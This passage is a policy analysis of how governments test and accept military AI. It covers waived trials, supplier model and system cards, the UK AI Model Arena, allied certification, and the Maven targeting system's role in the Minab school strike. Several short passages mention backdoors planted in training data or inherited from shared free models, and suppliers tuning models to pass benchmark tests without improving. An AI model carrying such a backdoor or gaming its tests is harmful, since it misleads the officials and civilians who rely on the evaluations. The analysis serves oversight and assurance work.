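Some oversight can be cut without losing evidence. If two offices require nearly identical reports on the same trial, dropping one saves time and doesn't change the trial. Hegseth's strategy doesn't distinguish such paperwork from the tests themselves, and it includes no figures for how much delay each causes.

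Cutting a test is a harder choice. Suppose a regiment's drones film 10,000 armoured vehicles a month, and its current detector misses 5% of them. The supplier expects a new version to miss 3%, and a trial would take two months. If the supplier is right, waiting for the trial means 400 extra missed vehicles. But if the new version has a hidden fault and misses 12%, the regiment will miss 700 more vehicles a month than it does now, until somebody notices. If *q* is the probability of such a fault and *T* is the number of months before anyone notices it, skipping the trial is better only when

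(1 − *q*) × 400 > *q* × 700 × *T*

If a fault would go unnoticed for a year, the regiment should skip the trial only when the chance of a fault is below about 4.5%. If someone would notice it within a month, the threshold rises to about 36%. Both figures assume that the trial would reveal the fault and that every miss does equal harm.

The case for speed is therefore much stronger where people can spot faults quickly and return to the old version. This is true of many office tools, since a clerk can usually check a summary against the original. It is often not true of a vehicle detector, because analysts rarely learn about the vehicles it missed. Three of the ten components in the audit could not confirm that they would continuously monitor their systems' outputs. Where faults are hard to spot, removing a test before fielding would take away much of the evidence about a system, leaving users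 to rely largely on the supplier's word.

The assumption of equal harm fails for weapons, because shooting down one friendly aircraft may outweigh many successful engagements. Yet the Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement not set by statute. Directive 3000.09 and the 2020 principles are departmental policy, so on a literal reading the board could waive a senior review or a regression test. The strategy doesn't require the board to publish its waivers or name the official who accepts the added risk. A public list of waivers would take little time to keep, and GAO could use it to see which tests the department had waived.

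## Evidence from suppliers and allies

If the Pentagon waives a test, it may have to take a supplier's word about a system. Even a ministry that tests everything it buys depends on suppliers for much of its evidence, because only the company that trained a model is likely to know which data it used and how many versions it discarded. Allies also produce evidence, such as trial results for a system that several countries want to use. A ministry can safely rely on evidence from suppliers and allies only if it has enough access to find errors and staff who would recognise them.

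### What Britain requires of suppliers

The MOD directive holds AI that the ministry buys to the same standard as AI it builds. It acknowledges that this is harder to achieve than with ordinary software, and that project teams may have to do extra assurance work where a supplier's evidence falls short. Teams must make suppliers show they are competent to deliver the product. If a model will go into a safety-related system, for instance, the supplier needs suitable people, processes and experience, as well as evidence to support the safety argument.

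Most developers build on software and data from elsewhere, some of it free to download. The directive requires their suppliers to argue convincingly that these components have not undermined confidence in the finished system. It also requires a record of where all training and test data came from, to show that the data is fit for purpose, lawful and free of weaknesses planted by an enemy.

These two duties can be hard to meet together. Suppose the company behind the invented vehicle detector took a free image-recognition model, trained by others on millions of internet pictures, and retrained it on 40,000 pictures of vehicles. The company can document its own pictures but not the original ones if the free model's makers never listed them, and the directive, read literally, covers both sets. Good test results would help, but they would not rule out a backdoor whose trigger the testers do not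 know. The officer who owns the risk could accept the missing records or pay for a model trained from scratch, which would probably perform worse with so few pictures.

Before anyone reuses an existing model, the risk owner must have access to information about its assumptions, known errors and operational design domain. But the directive only recommends that teams consider access to data, algorithms and models in their contracts, and settle who owns them. A team that leaves out those terms may have to understand a model without having a right to the information it needs. The US Air Force described much the same problem to GAO's auditors. The directive also recommends checking whether foreign export controls apply to the data, since they could stop Britain from retraining a system it already owns.

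### Model cards and system cards

Suppliers often publish a model card, a short document that gives a model's purpose, training data, test results and known limitations. A system card covers the whole product, including any other models, the safeguards and the screen that users see. For the detector, a model card would report how many vehicles it misses in pictures, and a system card would also describe the software that converts a position in a picture into a map reference.

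The fullest British proposal for using such documents is *Assurance of Third-Party AI Systems for UK National Security* (Powell and Oswald, 2024), from the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. It draws on interviews with 28 people from government, industry and academia, and on a workshop with 11 industry representatives. Powell and Oswald found that model cards are easy to complete and compare, and already familiar to developers. GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, built a repository called Bailo in which each card goes through a technical review and a policy review.

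The main weakness of model cards is that they rarely separate claims from evidence. One official told Powell and Oswald that "it is possible for people to just write down an opinion". Suppliers also tend to use the card to sell the product. System cards have a less standard layout. OpenAI's card for GPT-4 was long and free-form, so a reader could easily find its evidence convincing without noticing what was missing.

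An assurance case addresses the weakness of model cards by linking each claim to its evidence. But a full case takes a lot of work to write and review, and every case has its own structure, so a buyer would struggle to compare two suppliers. Powell and Oswald therefore propose a system card with fixed sections and stricter rules on evidence. The completed card would serve as the assurance case.

### What goes on the card

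The proposed card has six sections. The table gives the main contents of each, with a hypothetical entry for a regiment buying the vehicle detector.

| Section | Main contents | Example for the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | Version, purpose, main concerns, and who fills in and reviews the card | Version 3, for one regiment's analysts |
| Mission and law | Permitted and prohibited uses, legal basis, alternatives without AI, licence terms | Comparison with analysts who search the pictures unaided |
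| Supply chain | Who did each stage of the work; where the data, hardware, computing power and models came from | The free model on which the company built |
| Performance and security | Results for the intended use, reasons for choosing those measures, attempts to attack the system | Miss rates by terrain and light; trials with painted vehicles |
| Ethics | Work on fairness, transparency and accountability, empowerment, and privacy | How the company handled footage of civilians |
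| Updates | Plans for monitoring, review and new versions | Trials to repeat after retraining |

The buyer completes the section on mission and law without the supplier, because it covers the buyer's own purpose and legal powers. The supplier's help matters most for the supply chain. The card names a contact at each organisation involved, ideally including at least one person with security clearance who can speak openly about sensitive uses. Officials can also attach reports from visits to the supplier and an assessment of whether its other customers raise security concerns.

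For performance, the buyer would see results at several settings of the system. The detector gives each object a confidence score and marks those above a threshold, which someone has to choose. Suppose a test area contains 100 armoured vehicles:

| Threshold | Vehicles found | False marks | Recall (share of vehicles found) | Precision (share of marks that are correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 97 | 40 | 97% | 71% |
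| 0.9 | 85 | 5 | 85% | 94% |

A salesperson could truthfully advertise 97% recall and 94% precision, although neither threshold achieves both. The card would prevent this by giving both figures for each threshold and stating which threshold the regiment will use. Powell and Oswald also expect the buyer will usually have to run its own performance tests, because a supplier cannot fully reproduce the conditions of use.

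The security evidence is less developed. A supplier could submit reports from people who tried to attack the system, or show that it followed guidelines from the National Cyber Security Centre. But several security standards were still in draft in 2024, and one official said the field needed "way, way more research". The ethics section had a similar gap, because the national security agencies had not agreed on a set of principles. Powell and Oswald used GCHQ's list of ethical challenges in the meantime.

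Buyers also need to decide which kinds of test to accept. If every supplier uses the same tests, the results are easy to compare, but the tests may not suit every product. If suppliers choose their own, a buyer may receive reports that all measure different things. Powell and Oswald recommend a short list of approved methods, with advice on choosing between them. Suppliers would still have some choice and would presumably pick the method that made their product look best, so the buyer should ask why they chose it.

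### Reviewers and contracts

Powell and Oswald want technical, legal and ethical specialists to review the card, and they separate filling it in from assessing it. Many departments lack these specialists, so Powell and Oswald recommend that the government's centres of AI expertise help. Interviewees warned that without such expertise, reviews could become a rubber stamp and give false confidence.

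Suppliers have commercial reasons to hold back information, such as trade secrets and doubts about whether they had the right to use their training data. Powell and Oswald therefore recommend specially drafted contract clauses to compel disclosure. For the detector, the clauses might let the ministry's specialists inspect the training pictures and require the company to report every version it tested and give notice before changing the model. The buyer has most influence before signing, so officials should ask for this information in the invitation to tender. If a supplier cannot or will not provide it, the buyer has to fill the gaps it can and decide whether to accept the remaining risk.

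Powell and Oswald proposed the card before it had been tried on a real system, and they recommended trials on particular uses. It could also favour large companies, which can afford staff to complete it, and this would be a drawback if a small firm had the best detector. The ministry has adopted part of the idea, since the MOD directive's cover note lists a template model card among its internal guidance.

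### The AI Model Arena

A buyer can also test suppliers' models itself before signing a contract. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Launching the AI Model Arena* (2025) announced a secure platform where companies demonstrate their models on defence tasks. The Defence AI Centre runs it, working with the British company Advai and a government investment fund. The platform went live in March 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI in defence when supplier guardrails meet operational reality*.

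*The AI Model Arena* (Fawcett, 2025), an article on Advai's website, describes a system that measures the performance, reliability, robustness and security of up to 100 AI models at once. A reliable model behaves consistently in normal conditions, a robust one in unusual conditions, and a secure one when someone is trying to deceive it. Advai works with the customer to design tests for each task. Suppliers submit trained models through a common software interface, and every model takes the same tests. The results go into a secure dashboard with live leaderboards.

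Advai says the Arena can evaluate up to 20 times more models than a traditional pilot project, in half the time and at lower cost. The company is selling the platform, and the article gives no data to support these figures. Advai's independence from the model suppliers is more convincing, because its business is finding faults in AI rather than making it. But it depends on the defence ministry for work. *When AI assurance saves lives* describes how the Defence and Security Accelerator (DASA), the government funding body that published it, has supported Advai since 2020.

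A competition that opened in September 2026 gives a better idea of what suppliers receive. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *DDAITF/008 Computer Vision Capability*, the ministry wanted models that recognise military objects for swarms of autonomous drones on land. The timetable had three stages:

1. From 16 September to 11 October, companies would test their models on an initial set of data and get feedback on the results.
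2. From 14 to 30 October, those selected would work with military users on more representative data.
3. In early 2027, the successful ones would continue developing their models with the ministry.

The ministry does not appear to have published results from this or any other Arena competition. It could reasonably keep named models' scores secret, but it could publish the number of entrants and the share that failed each kind of test without helping an enemy much. Those figures would show how reliable suppliers' claims generally are.

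### What an Arena score leaves out

Picking the best of many models makes the winner look better than it is. Suppose 100 companies enter detectors that all miss 5% of vehicles in the long run, and each detector is tested on 1,000 vehicles. If their errors are independent, the winner will typically miss only about 34 vehicles, or 3.4%, by luck, and will miss about 5% on new pictures. Real detectors miss many of the same vehicles, so the effect would be smaller, but the ministry should still retest the winner on new pictures. This would also help because suppliers who get feedback may learn to pass the Arena's tests without getting better at the task.

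The score also covers only the model, not the drone. Karner and colleagues note that competitions of this kind make it hard to test AI once it is part of a vehicle or a larger system. In a swarm, for example, two drones may look at the same vehicle. If each drone misses one vehicle in 20 and their errors are independent, both will miss it only once in 400 times. But if the drones run the same model and view the vehicle from similar angles, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and at worst two drones are no better than one. The score also doesn't measure what the swarm does after it finds something, or whether its operator can stop it.

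The ministry recognises this limit, since its announcement describes more comprehensive testing before deployment for any model that passes. Yet it predicts that the Arena will "ultimately deliver the same insight as more intensive review techniques", only faster. That seems unlikely except for a stand-alone model. An Arena test cannot establish where the training data came from, so a buyer would still need the supply chain section of a system card.

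According to CSIS, the ministry's new procurement process, in force since April 2026, puts AI and other software on a three-month fast track, compared with an earlier average of 6.5 years. A supplier that has kept records of its data from the beginning can hand them over at once, but one that starts tracing its data only when the ministry asks may not finish in three months.

### Paying someone else to check

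A ministry without enough specialists can hire an outside firm to assess suppliers' claims. Officials told Karner and colleagues that companies that vouch for their own products are not independent judges of them. The researchers conducted 15 interviews between August and October 2025, and reviewed government guidance and public information on the assurance market.

Researchers found that British security bodies assure AI in very different ways. Intelligence agencies do most assurance themselves because they adopted AI before there was much of a market for checking it. Police forces had live facial recognition independently tested for accuracy and bias by the National Physical Laboratory, which subcontracted a private company. Defence uses a mixture of internal and external assurance. Several interviewees called outside help "critical" because the ministry lacks the skills and resources to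 do everything itself.

Several things limit the supply of good outside assurance. Assurance firms often cannot see the training data or learn how the armed forces will use a system. Many focus on the most advanced general-purpose models, but defence also needs help with much simpler AI. Official guidance is too general for a firm to know what pass mark to apply. Contracts are often short, which makes it risky for a small firm to hire specialists or build testing tools for defence.

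On the demand side, some buyers assume that anything the ministry has bought must already have been through assurance, while others see assurance as box-ticking. Buyers also have no certification scheme for telling good assurance firms from bad ones, so they often use their own processes instead. Much of the funding for autonomy in British defence was not due until 2027.

One interviewee suggested that the government set the criteria and thresholds, companies build and assure systems to meet them, and the government then validate the results, either itself or through another firm. This is probably the most practical arrangement for a ministry short of specialists, since checking a sample of someone else's work takes fewer people than doing all of it. However, the directive does not set the thresholds this arrangement requires.

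The study's recommendations are partly meant to promote economic growth. AI assurance contributed an estimated £1.01 billion to the British economy in 2024, and the government hopes for £18.8 billion by 2035. A bigger market would give the ministry more choice, but it would not necessarily make the checks stricter. If suppliers choose and pay the firms that assess them, a firm that fails too many products will lose customers. The ministry could avoid this problem by choosing the assessor itself, even if the supplier pays.

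### How governments adapt their buying

Other governments have the same difficulty. In *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, Goussac and Boulanin (2026) of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, examined how Ukraine, the United States and Britain are trying to buy military AI faster. They used public documents, interviews and a closed workshop.

In traditional procurement, a ministry specifies what it needs, waits for a finished product and tests it before accepting it. This process suits an aircraft or a missile better than a machine-learning model. Some companies also sell AI as a service, with continual updates, so there may never be a finished product to accept. Goussac and Boulanin describe the resulting dilemma for an agency, which can wait until a system meets the established standard or change the standard to suit AI.

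Ukraine has had the strongest reason not to wait, because Russian jamming cuts the radio links of remotely controlled drones. In April 2023, its government set up Brave1, an initiative to connect the armed forces with technology companies and speed up development and operational testing. Wartime testing exposes systems to realistic conditions that a peacetime test range cannot reproduce. But it is a harsh way to discover faults, and the lessons may not last, because an enemy's countermeasures can remove an advantage within months.

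The researchers identify three ways in which governments are adapting: working more closely with suppliers, buying in small repeated steps, and trying new methods of assurance. All three could help or harm. Working closely with a supplier can show whether the ministry really needs AI for a task, but officials who have spent a year developing a product with a company may become reluctant to reject it. Buying in steps gives the ministry several chances to stop, provided someone is accountable for the decision at each one. Goussac and Boulanin found it hard to establish how governments apply their responsible AI commitments within these faster processes, so there is little evidence yet on whether the benefits outweigh the harms.

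They recommend that governments publish what they expect from suppliers, including acceptable error rates, confidence thresholds, documents and test methods. A supplier could then design the detector to meet the requirement from the start. If a ministry published exact limits for a particular weapon, an enemy could learn how often it fails. The ministry could instead publish the test methods and documents it wants and give the limits only to cleared bidders.

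### When an ally has already approved a system

NATO lists six principles that its members have agreed on for the responsible use of AI: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. The alliance adopted its AI strategy in 2021 and set up a Data and AI Review Board in 2022, according to *Responsible AI and data exploitation at NATO* (Nguyen, 2024).

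On 7 February 2023, the board began work on a certification standard that companies and armed forces could use to check new projects against the principles. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Starts Work on Artificial Intelligence Certification Standard* (2023) gave the end of that year as the deadline. It is unclear whether the board met it. The MOD directive's cover note calls a common approach among allies vital, partly because their forces have to work together.

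A shared standard would help only if each country could see what lay behind another's certificate. Suppose an ally has certified the vehicle detector and offers it to Britain. The "reliability" principle does not specify how many vehicles a detector may miss, so the British team would want to know at least:

- which version the ally tested, and on what camera and computer
- the terrain, weather and light in the trial, and any attempts to deceive the detector
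- how many vehicles were in the trial, how many the detector missed, and how many other versions failed
- who ran the trial, who set the pass mark and who accepted the residual risk
- which changes would make the certificate invalid.

Britain would not have to repeat the whole trial. When a system has shown its performance in one environment but will operate in another, the directive requires teams to analyse the differences, and a small trial can test whether those differences matter. Suppose the ally's certificate reports a miss rate of 3%, and Britain tests the detector on 200 vehicles in its own conditions, accepting up to ten misses. If the true rate is still 3%, the detector will pass about 96% of the time. If British conditions raise the rate to 10%, it will pass only about 1% of the time. The small trial is much worse at detecting a modest decline, because a detector that missed 5%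 of vehicles would still pass more than half the time.

Secrecy limits what the ally can share. The trial pictures might reveal how well its cameras work or where its drones have flown, and a full list of the detector's weaknesses would help an enemy. If the ally trained the model on classified data, it might not be allowed to hand over the model either. British testers could instead take their own pictures to a secure site in the ally's country, run the detector there and bring home only the results. They would learn how it performs in British conditions without seeing how it works, though they would still have to trust the ally about the training data.

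Legal differences are harder to work around. Britain must review new weapons under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I. The United States has not ratified that protocol and reviews weapons under its own policy. Two countries bound by the same treaty may still disagree about whether a detector that sometimes mistakes ambulances for fighting vehicles is good enough to guide an attack. So although Britain could accept an ally's measurements after checking them, British lawyers would still have to review the weapon and a British official would have to accept the risk.

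Several certificates may also provide less evidence than they appear to. If three allies approve detectors from three companies that all built on the same free model, a backdoor in that model could affect all three detectors. The allies could discover the shared dependence only if each supplier had disclosed where its model came from and the allies then compared their records.

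## The Maven targeting system and the record of decisions

Several reviews of a bombing target can all miss the same error if every reviewer relies on the same outdated record. Officials have told several news organisations that an outdated record led to an American missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of Operation Epic Fury. US forces used the Maven Smart System in that campaign, which finds and ranks possible targets and helps people choose how to strike them. The Pentagon has not published its findings on the school strike, and accounts of Maven's part in it differ.

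### From sensor to strike

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its forces, beginning with drone video that analysts had no time to watch. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir soon stepped in. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* distinguishes the wider programme, which also covers image-recognition models, from the Smart System, the platform on which people use the results. The platform (Maven, for short) takes a user from raw data to a strike in roughly six steps:

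1. Maven gathers drone video, satellite images, radar data, intercepted signals and documents on one map. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed it from 179 sources in 2024.
2. Image-recognition models search the pictures and put a yellow box around each possible target. Analysts can confirm or correct the labels.
3. A user selects a target. Maven can also suggest targets and help staff rank them, according to Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*.
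4. An algorithm proposes and ranks aircraft or other weapons for the strike, using limits such as distance, fuel and time to strike.
5. A person chooses one and orders the strike.
6. The user watches the effects through the same sensors.

Palantir's AIP product brought language models into Maven, with Anthropic's Claude as the underlying model. They are used mainly in the steps before the decision. Analysts can use them to ask questions in plain English, summarise documents, or look for patterns across thousands of detections. Palantir's demonstrations also show an assistant proposing courses of action.

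Accounts differ on how close Claude comes to choosing targets. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude "does not directly create targets" but helps to identify points of interest. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) states that Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets on the first day. The accounts may differ partly in wording, since a point of interest becomes a target once somebody adds it to a list.

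A language model's output is also harder to check than a yellow box on an image. An analyst can look inside the box and see whether it contains a missile launcher. To check a summary of 40 intelligence reports, the analyst would have to read the reports, which is the work the summary was meant to save.

In March 2026 Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a permanent programme with its own place in the budget, and moved it under CDAO. The office that oversees responsible AI across the Pentagon therefore also runs and publicly promotes the Pentagon's best-known AI system.

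### Speed and volume in Operation Epic Fury

The campaign began at 1.15 a.m. Washington time on 28 February. CENTCOM's *U.S. Forces Launch Operation Epic Fury* (2026) lists the targets as command centres of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), air defences, missile and drone launch sites, and airfields. In March Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, praised AI tools that sift data in seconds, but DefenseScoop noted that he named no particular system. According to Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026), however, senior officials said that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons.

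The fullest official account is the testimony that Cameron Stanley, the head of CDAO, gave to Congress in May. Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*, says Maven and a companion data platform enabled US forces to strike more than 13,000 targets. Other figures come from a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, from Al-Monitor (2026), and from Bloomberg's anonymous sources, cited in EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

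| Figure | Date and conditions | Source |
|---|---|---|
| About 20 people matched a targeting cell of more than 2,000 | Army exercises in 2023–24, compared with the Iraq war | An assessment quoted by CSIS |
| Image recognition made targeting ten times faster, and language models five times faster again | No test conditions given; an anonymous official | Manson's book, quoted by CSIS |
| 5,000 targets in a day | No test conditions given | Manson's book, cited by Kane and Chaudhry |
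| More than 1,000 targets struck in 24 hours | First day of the war, 2026 | CSIS |
| 300 to 500 targets a day | After three weeks of war | Al-Monitor, citing CSIS |
| 13,000 strikes | 38 days of war | Kane and Chaudhry, citing Pentagon data |
| Targeting cut "from days into seconds", and its coordination from weeks to hours | The same war, as described in May 2026 | Stanley |
| Work on lists of proposed targets cut from hours to minutes | The same war, compared with earlier conflicts | Bloomberg's sources, relayed by EconoTimes |

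All these figures measure speed, staffing or volume. The strike totals also depend on how many aircraft and missiles were available, so they describe the campaign more than the software.

Comparisons with earlier wars are also unreliable. CSIS calls the first day's total ten times what was possible before Maven, which implies a limit of about 100 targets a day. Kane and Chaudhry put the pace at more than double that at the start of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which suggests that American forces managed several hundred a day without Maven. Both can be right only if they count different things, such as newly found targets in one case and all targets in the other.

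Stanley told Congress that "the question now is not whether it works", but the testimony does not give an error rate, the share of Maven's suggestions that analysts rejected, or the number of strikes that hit something other than the intended kind of target. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment to Al-Monitor on how Maven had performed in the war.

High volume is also weak evidence that the system met the commander's need. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, said that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. By July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted, but in late November Iran was still attacking US forces in the region.

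### Why an accurate detector can be mostly wrong

An error rate would still need careful reading. Suppose the invented vehicle detector searches an area with 10,000 objects, of which 100 are military targets. Its sensitivity (recall) is 95%, and so is its specificity, the share of non-targets that it does not flag.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Other objects | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
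| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

The detector is right about 9,500 of the 10,000 objects, so its maker can truthfully advertise 95% accuracy, but software that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate. Only 95 of the detector's 590 flags are targets, a precision of 16%. The other 495 fall on tractors, buses and other harmless objects, because these far outnumber the targets.

If *s* is the sensitivity, *c* the specificity and *p* the share of objects that are targets, then

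precision = *sp* / [*sp* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*)]

With *p* = 0.01 this gives 16%. In a trial at a tank depot where half the objects were targets, the same detector would reach 95%. A buyer who saw only the depot result would greatly overestimate how well the detector would perform over a city.

Most of the safety in this example has to come from the people who check the flags, so their error rate matters at least as much as the detector's. If they approve every real target and reject 90% of the false ones, they will still approve about 50 harmless objects, a third of all their approvals. They have to reject 99% of the false flags to reduce that share to about 5%.

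A second detector with the same rates would raise precision to 78% if its errors were independent, because both detectors would flag about 90 targets and 25 harmless objects. If it made the same errors as the first, precision would stay at 16%.

The rates in the example are invented, and Maven's may be much better or worse. The calculation applies to searching for unknown objects. For a fixed site that has been on a target list for years, it matters more whether the list is still correct.

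### What a decision record has to hold

For investigators to reconstruct a bad strike, the record of it should hold at least eight things:

| Entry | What investigators could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Version of every model used, including any language model | Whether earlier test results applied |
| Inputs, with the date on which someone last verified each | Whether the information was out of date |
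| The software's output, ranking and confidence | Whether it proposed the target or only displayed it |
| What the operator saw, including warnings | Whether the operator could have noticed the problem |
| Time spent on the review | Whether a proper check was possible |
| Who approved the strike, and who objected | Who answers for the decision |
| Legal advice, with the facts the lawyer received | Whether the lawyer was assessing a barracks or a school |
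| Result of the strike | Whether the judgement was right |

Palantir describes Maven's display as live and synchronised, so someone who opens the same map a month after an approval may see corrected information instead of what the operator saw. Only a copy saved at the moment of approval would preserve the operator's view.

The record should also include suggested targets that reviewers rejected. If reviewers approved 990 of 1,000 suggestions, spending 20 seconds on each, auditors would have good reason to suspect that the review was a formality. They could not calculate the approval rate from approved strikes alone. A long review time does not prove careful review, however, because a file can stay open for ten minutes while the reviewer does something else.

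Maven is well suited to keeping such a record because selection, approval and monitoring all happen on one platform. Before it existed, staff moved detections by hand between eight or nine systems, so investigators would have had to piece the sequence together. But CSIS's detailed description of Maven's functions does not cover what the platform logs, how long it keeps the logs or who may read them. GAO's short description covers only what Maven detects in imagery and video. Neither description shows how much of the information in the table Maven could provide.

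The last entry, the result, depends on people outside the targeting staff. The Pentagon set up its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence in 2023, partly to learn from strikes that harmed civilians. During 2025 the centre shrank from 40 staff to nine and scrapped its database of civilian-harm records, according to an unreleased Pentagon report described by Turse (2026, *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*). The centre was also developing an AI assistant to speed up its assessments. The assistant may help the remaining staff write faster, but without the database it will have fewer past records to draw on.

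### The school at Minab

At about 10.45 a.m. local time on the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission reported that two American cruise missiles killed 157 people, including 123 children. Other counts run as high as 175. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Turse (2026) revealed in *Pentagon Report* that by 11 March a preliminary US military inquiry had concluded that American forces carried out the strike.

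The school building had once stood inside an IRGC compound. Air Force Times cites an Amnesty International analysis of satellite pictures in which a wall separating the two appears between 2013 and 2016. By 2026 the school had its own website. Officials familiar with the inquiry told Bloomberg that some intelligence analysts had noticed the changes, but nobody had entered them in the main targeting database, which still listed the site as an IRGC facility. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarises their account.

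Three sources told CNN that commanders had also been warned. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) reports their claim that the Pentagon's target-development platform displayed alerts about old intelligence, and that officials, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to verify it again. If so, the platform flagged the information as old, and the failure lay in how people responded to the alert.

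The main disagreement is over AI's role. Albergotti's sources, former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, said in March that human intelligence work was to blame. They thought the compound was probably on a list that Central Command had compiled over decades and military lawyers had examined. Reviewers would have looked at it again in the day or two before the strike. If they had noticed anything odd, they would normally have asked for software to compare old and new satellite images, which might well have revealed the wall. The sources did not know whether anyone had asked.

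In September, Bloomberg's sources described a larger role for Maven. They said that it recommended the site, among others, for attack on the first day, and that some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much. They did not say that the software ordered the strike. Bloomberg also reported that civilian-harm specialists had not assessed the site beforehand, and linked the lack of an assessment to the staff cuts.

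The two accounts are compatible if the school was already on the old list and Maven then ranked it for attack. Bloomberg's later account probably rests on better information because its sources took part in the inquiry, whereas some of Albergotti's were describing how such reviews usually work. Both accounts rely on anonymous sources. The New York Times reported that investigators examined whether AI was to blame, but the Pentagon has not announced a conclusion. On 12 March, more than 120 House Democrats asked whether Maven had identified the school as a target. Central Command declined to comment on AI's role because the investigation was still open (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The findings had not been released as of 26 November.

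A good decision record would settle much of this, and the answer would affect what needs fixing:

- If Maven only displayed a site that people had put on the list years earlier, the main repair is to the database.
- If it ranked the site highly despite the age of the information, its ranking should push such sites down or hold them back until someone checks them.
- If reviewers saw a warning and overrode it, commanders need to explain who allowed that and why.

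Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and made more use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). This could be a good use of the technology, because software can compare pictures of thousands of sites without tiring. But the software would need its own test on sites where the right answer is known.

### Whether a person's approval is enough

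Admiral Cooper says that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used* reports that Representative Rob Wittman, a Republican on the House Armed Services Committee, is also confident that a human is in the loop during strikes. On this view, Maven gives decision-makers better information, and they are still responsible for what they decide.

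The military also has a good argument that faster work need not mean less thought. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said that staff used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. If software collects the data, an analyst could finish sooner and still give the target more attention. People working without AI also make terrible mistakes. In 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people, which investigators blamed on human error.

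Critics reply that approval means little if the person giving it cannot check the recommendation. Witnesses made this point to Congress in September, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). Feldstein described the time available to review each target as "exceedingly small". Just Security likewise questions how much scrutiny was realistic on a day with more than 1,000 targets.

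The average of one target every 86 seconds for those 1,000 targets overstates the pressure, because many people can review targets at once and had probably examined many of the fixed sites long before the war. Staffing is a better measure. A cell of 20 people, the size praised in the Army exercises, has at most 480 hours in a day if everyone works around the clock, which leaves less than half an hour per target for everything the cell has to do. The real number of reviewers may have been much larger, since Maven has more than 50,000 users. But the reduction in staff that makes Maven attractive also removes people who might have noticed the wall.

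Deference to the software is harder to measure. Crews trusted Patriot's computer too readily in 2003, and Kane and Chaudhry expect language models to encourage the same habit because their recommendations are articulate and include precise coordinates. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and Project Maven's founding director, also warned of "short-circuiting critical human review". Bloomberg's sources described overconfidence among some staff at Central Command. Their accounts are direct evidence that overconfidence occurred, but they don't show how often.

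The Pentagon could run an exercise to test how often reviewers approve civilian sites as targets. Organisers would plant schools, clinics and other civilian sites among the recommendations, put reviewers under the same time pressure as in the war, and count how many of the planted sites they approved. If the reviewers caught all of 59 independent test sites, the Pentagon could conclude with 95% confidence, using the earlier formula, that they approve fewer than one in twenty. If they missed ten, commanders would know that a reviewer's signature was poor protection against strikes on civilian sites.

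An officer who approved a target listed in the database as a barracks, with no warning on the screen, may have acted reasonably, and the people who failed to update the database would be more to blame. An officer who dismissed a warning to save time would bear more of the blame. Cooper's assurance would be true in both cases, because a human made the final decision, but distinguishing them requires a record of what each officer saw. Human approval is worth keeping because it gives someone the chance to refuse. It secures accountability only if that person also has time, reliable information and the authority to say no, and if somebody examines the decision later.

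Larry Lewis, who advised the Pentagon and the State Department on civilian harm, considers that later examination most important. In his experience, civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that copies current practice can produce the same errors faster. He told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that would prevent civilian harm, so suppliers do not build them. Yet officials told Turse that the Pentagon's own civilian-protection centre was not allowed to investigate major incidents like Minab.

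There is little sign so far that Maven has made strikes safer for civilians. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined its early use in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced harm. Civilian harm rose after Maven was introduced, but that does not show that Maven caused the increase, since the number and type of strikes may also have changed.

*Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (Axios, 2026) describes a bipartisan bill in Congress that would require human oversight of intentionally lethal AI-enabled weapons. For five years, commanders would also have to verify AI-generated targets with a source that does not use AI. Missile defence would be exempt, which is sensible because its crews have so little time.

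The second requirement is more useful, but it might not have saved the school. A database maintained by hand would count as a non-AI source, and at Minab the database was wrong. The bill would offer better protection if it required a second source that was recent and independent of the first, such as a new satellite image.

Congress would also need information to enforce any such rule, but NOTUS found that leaders of the House defence committee did not know how the military was using AI in Iran. *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) sets out what lawmakers should ask officials about AI in targeting and the protection of civilians. Lawmakers could also request two totals that would not reveal any target's location: how long reviewers spent on each recommendation and how many they turned down, if Maven's logs hold this information.

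## The dispute over Claude and the testing of general-purpose models

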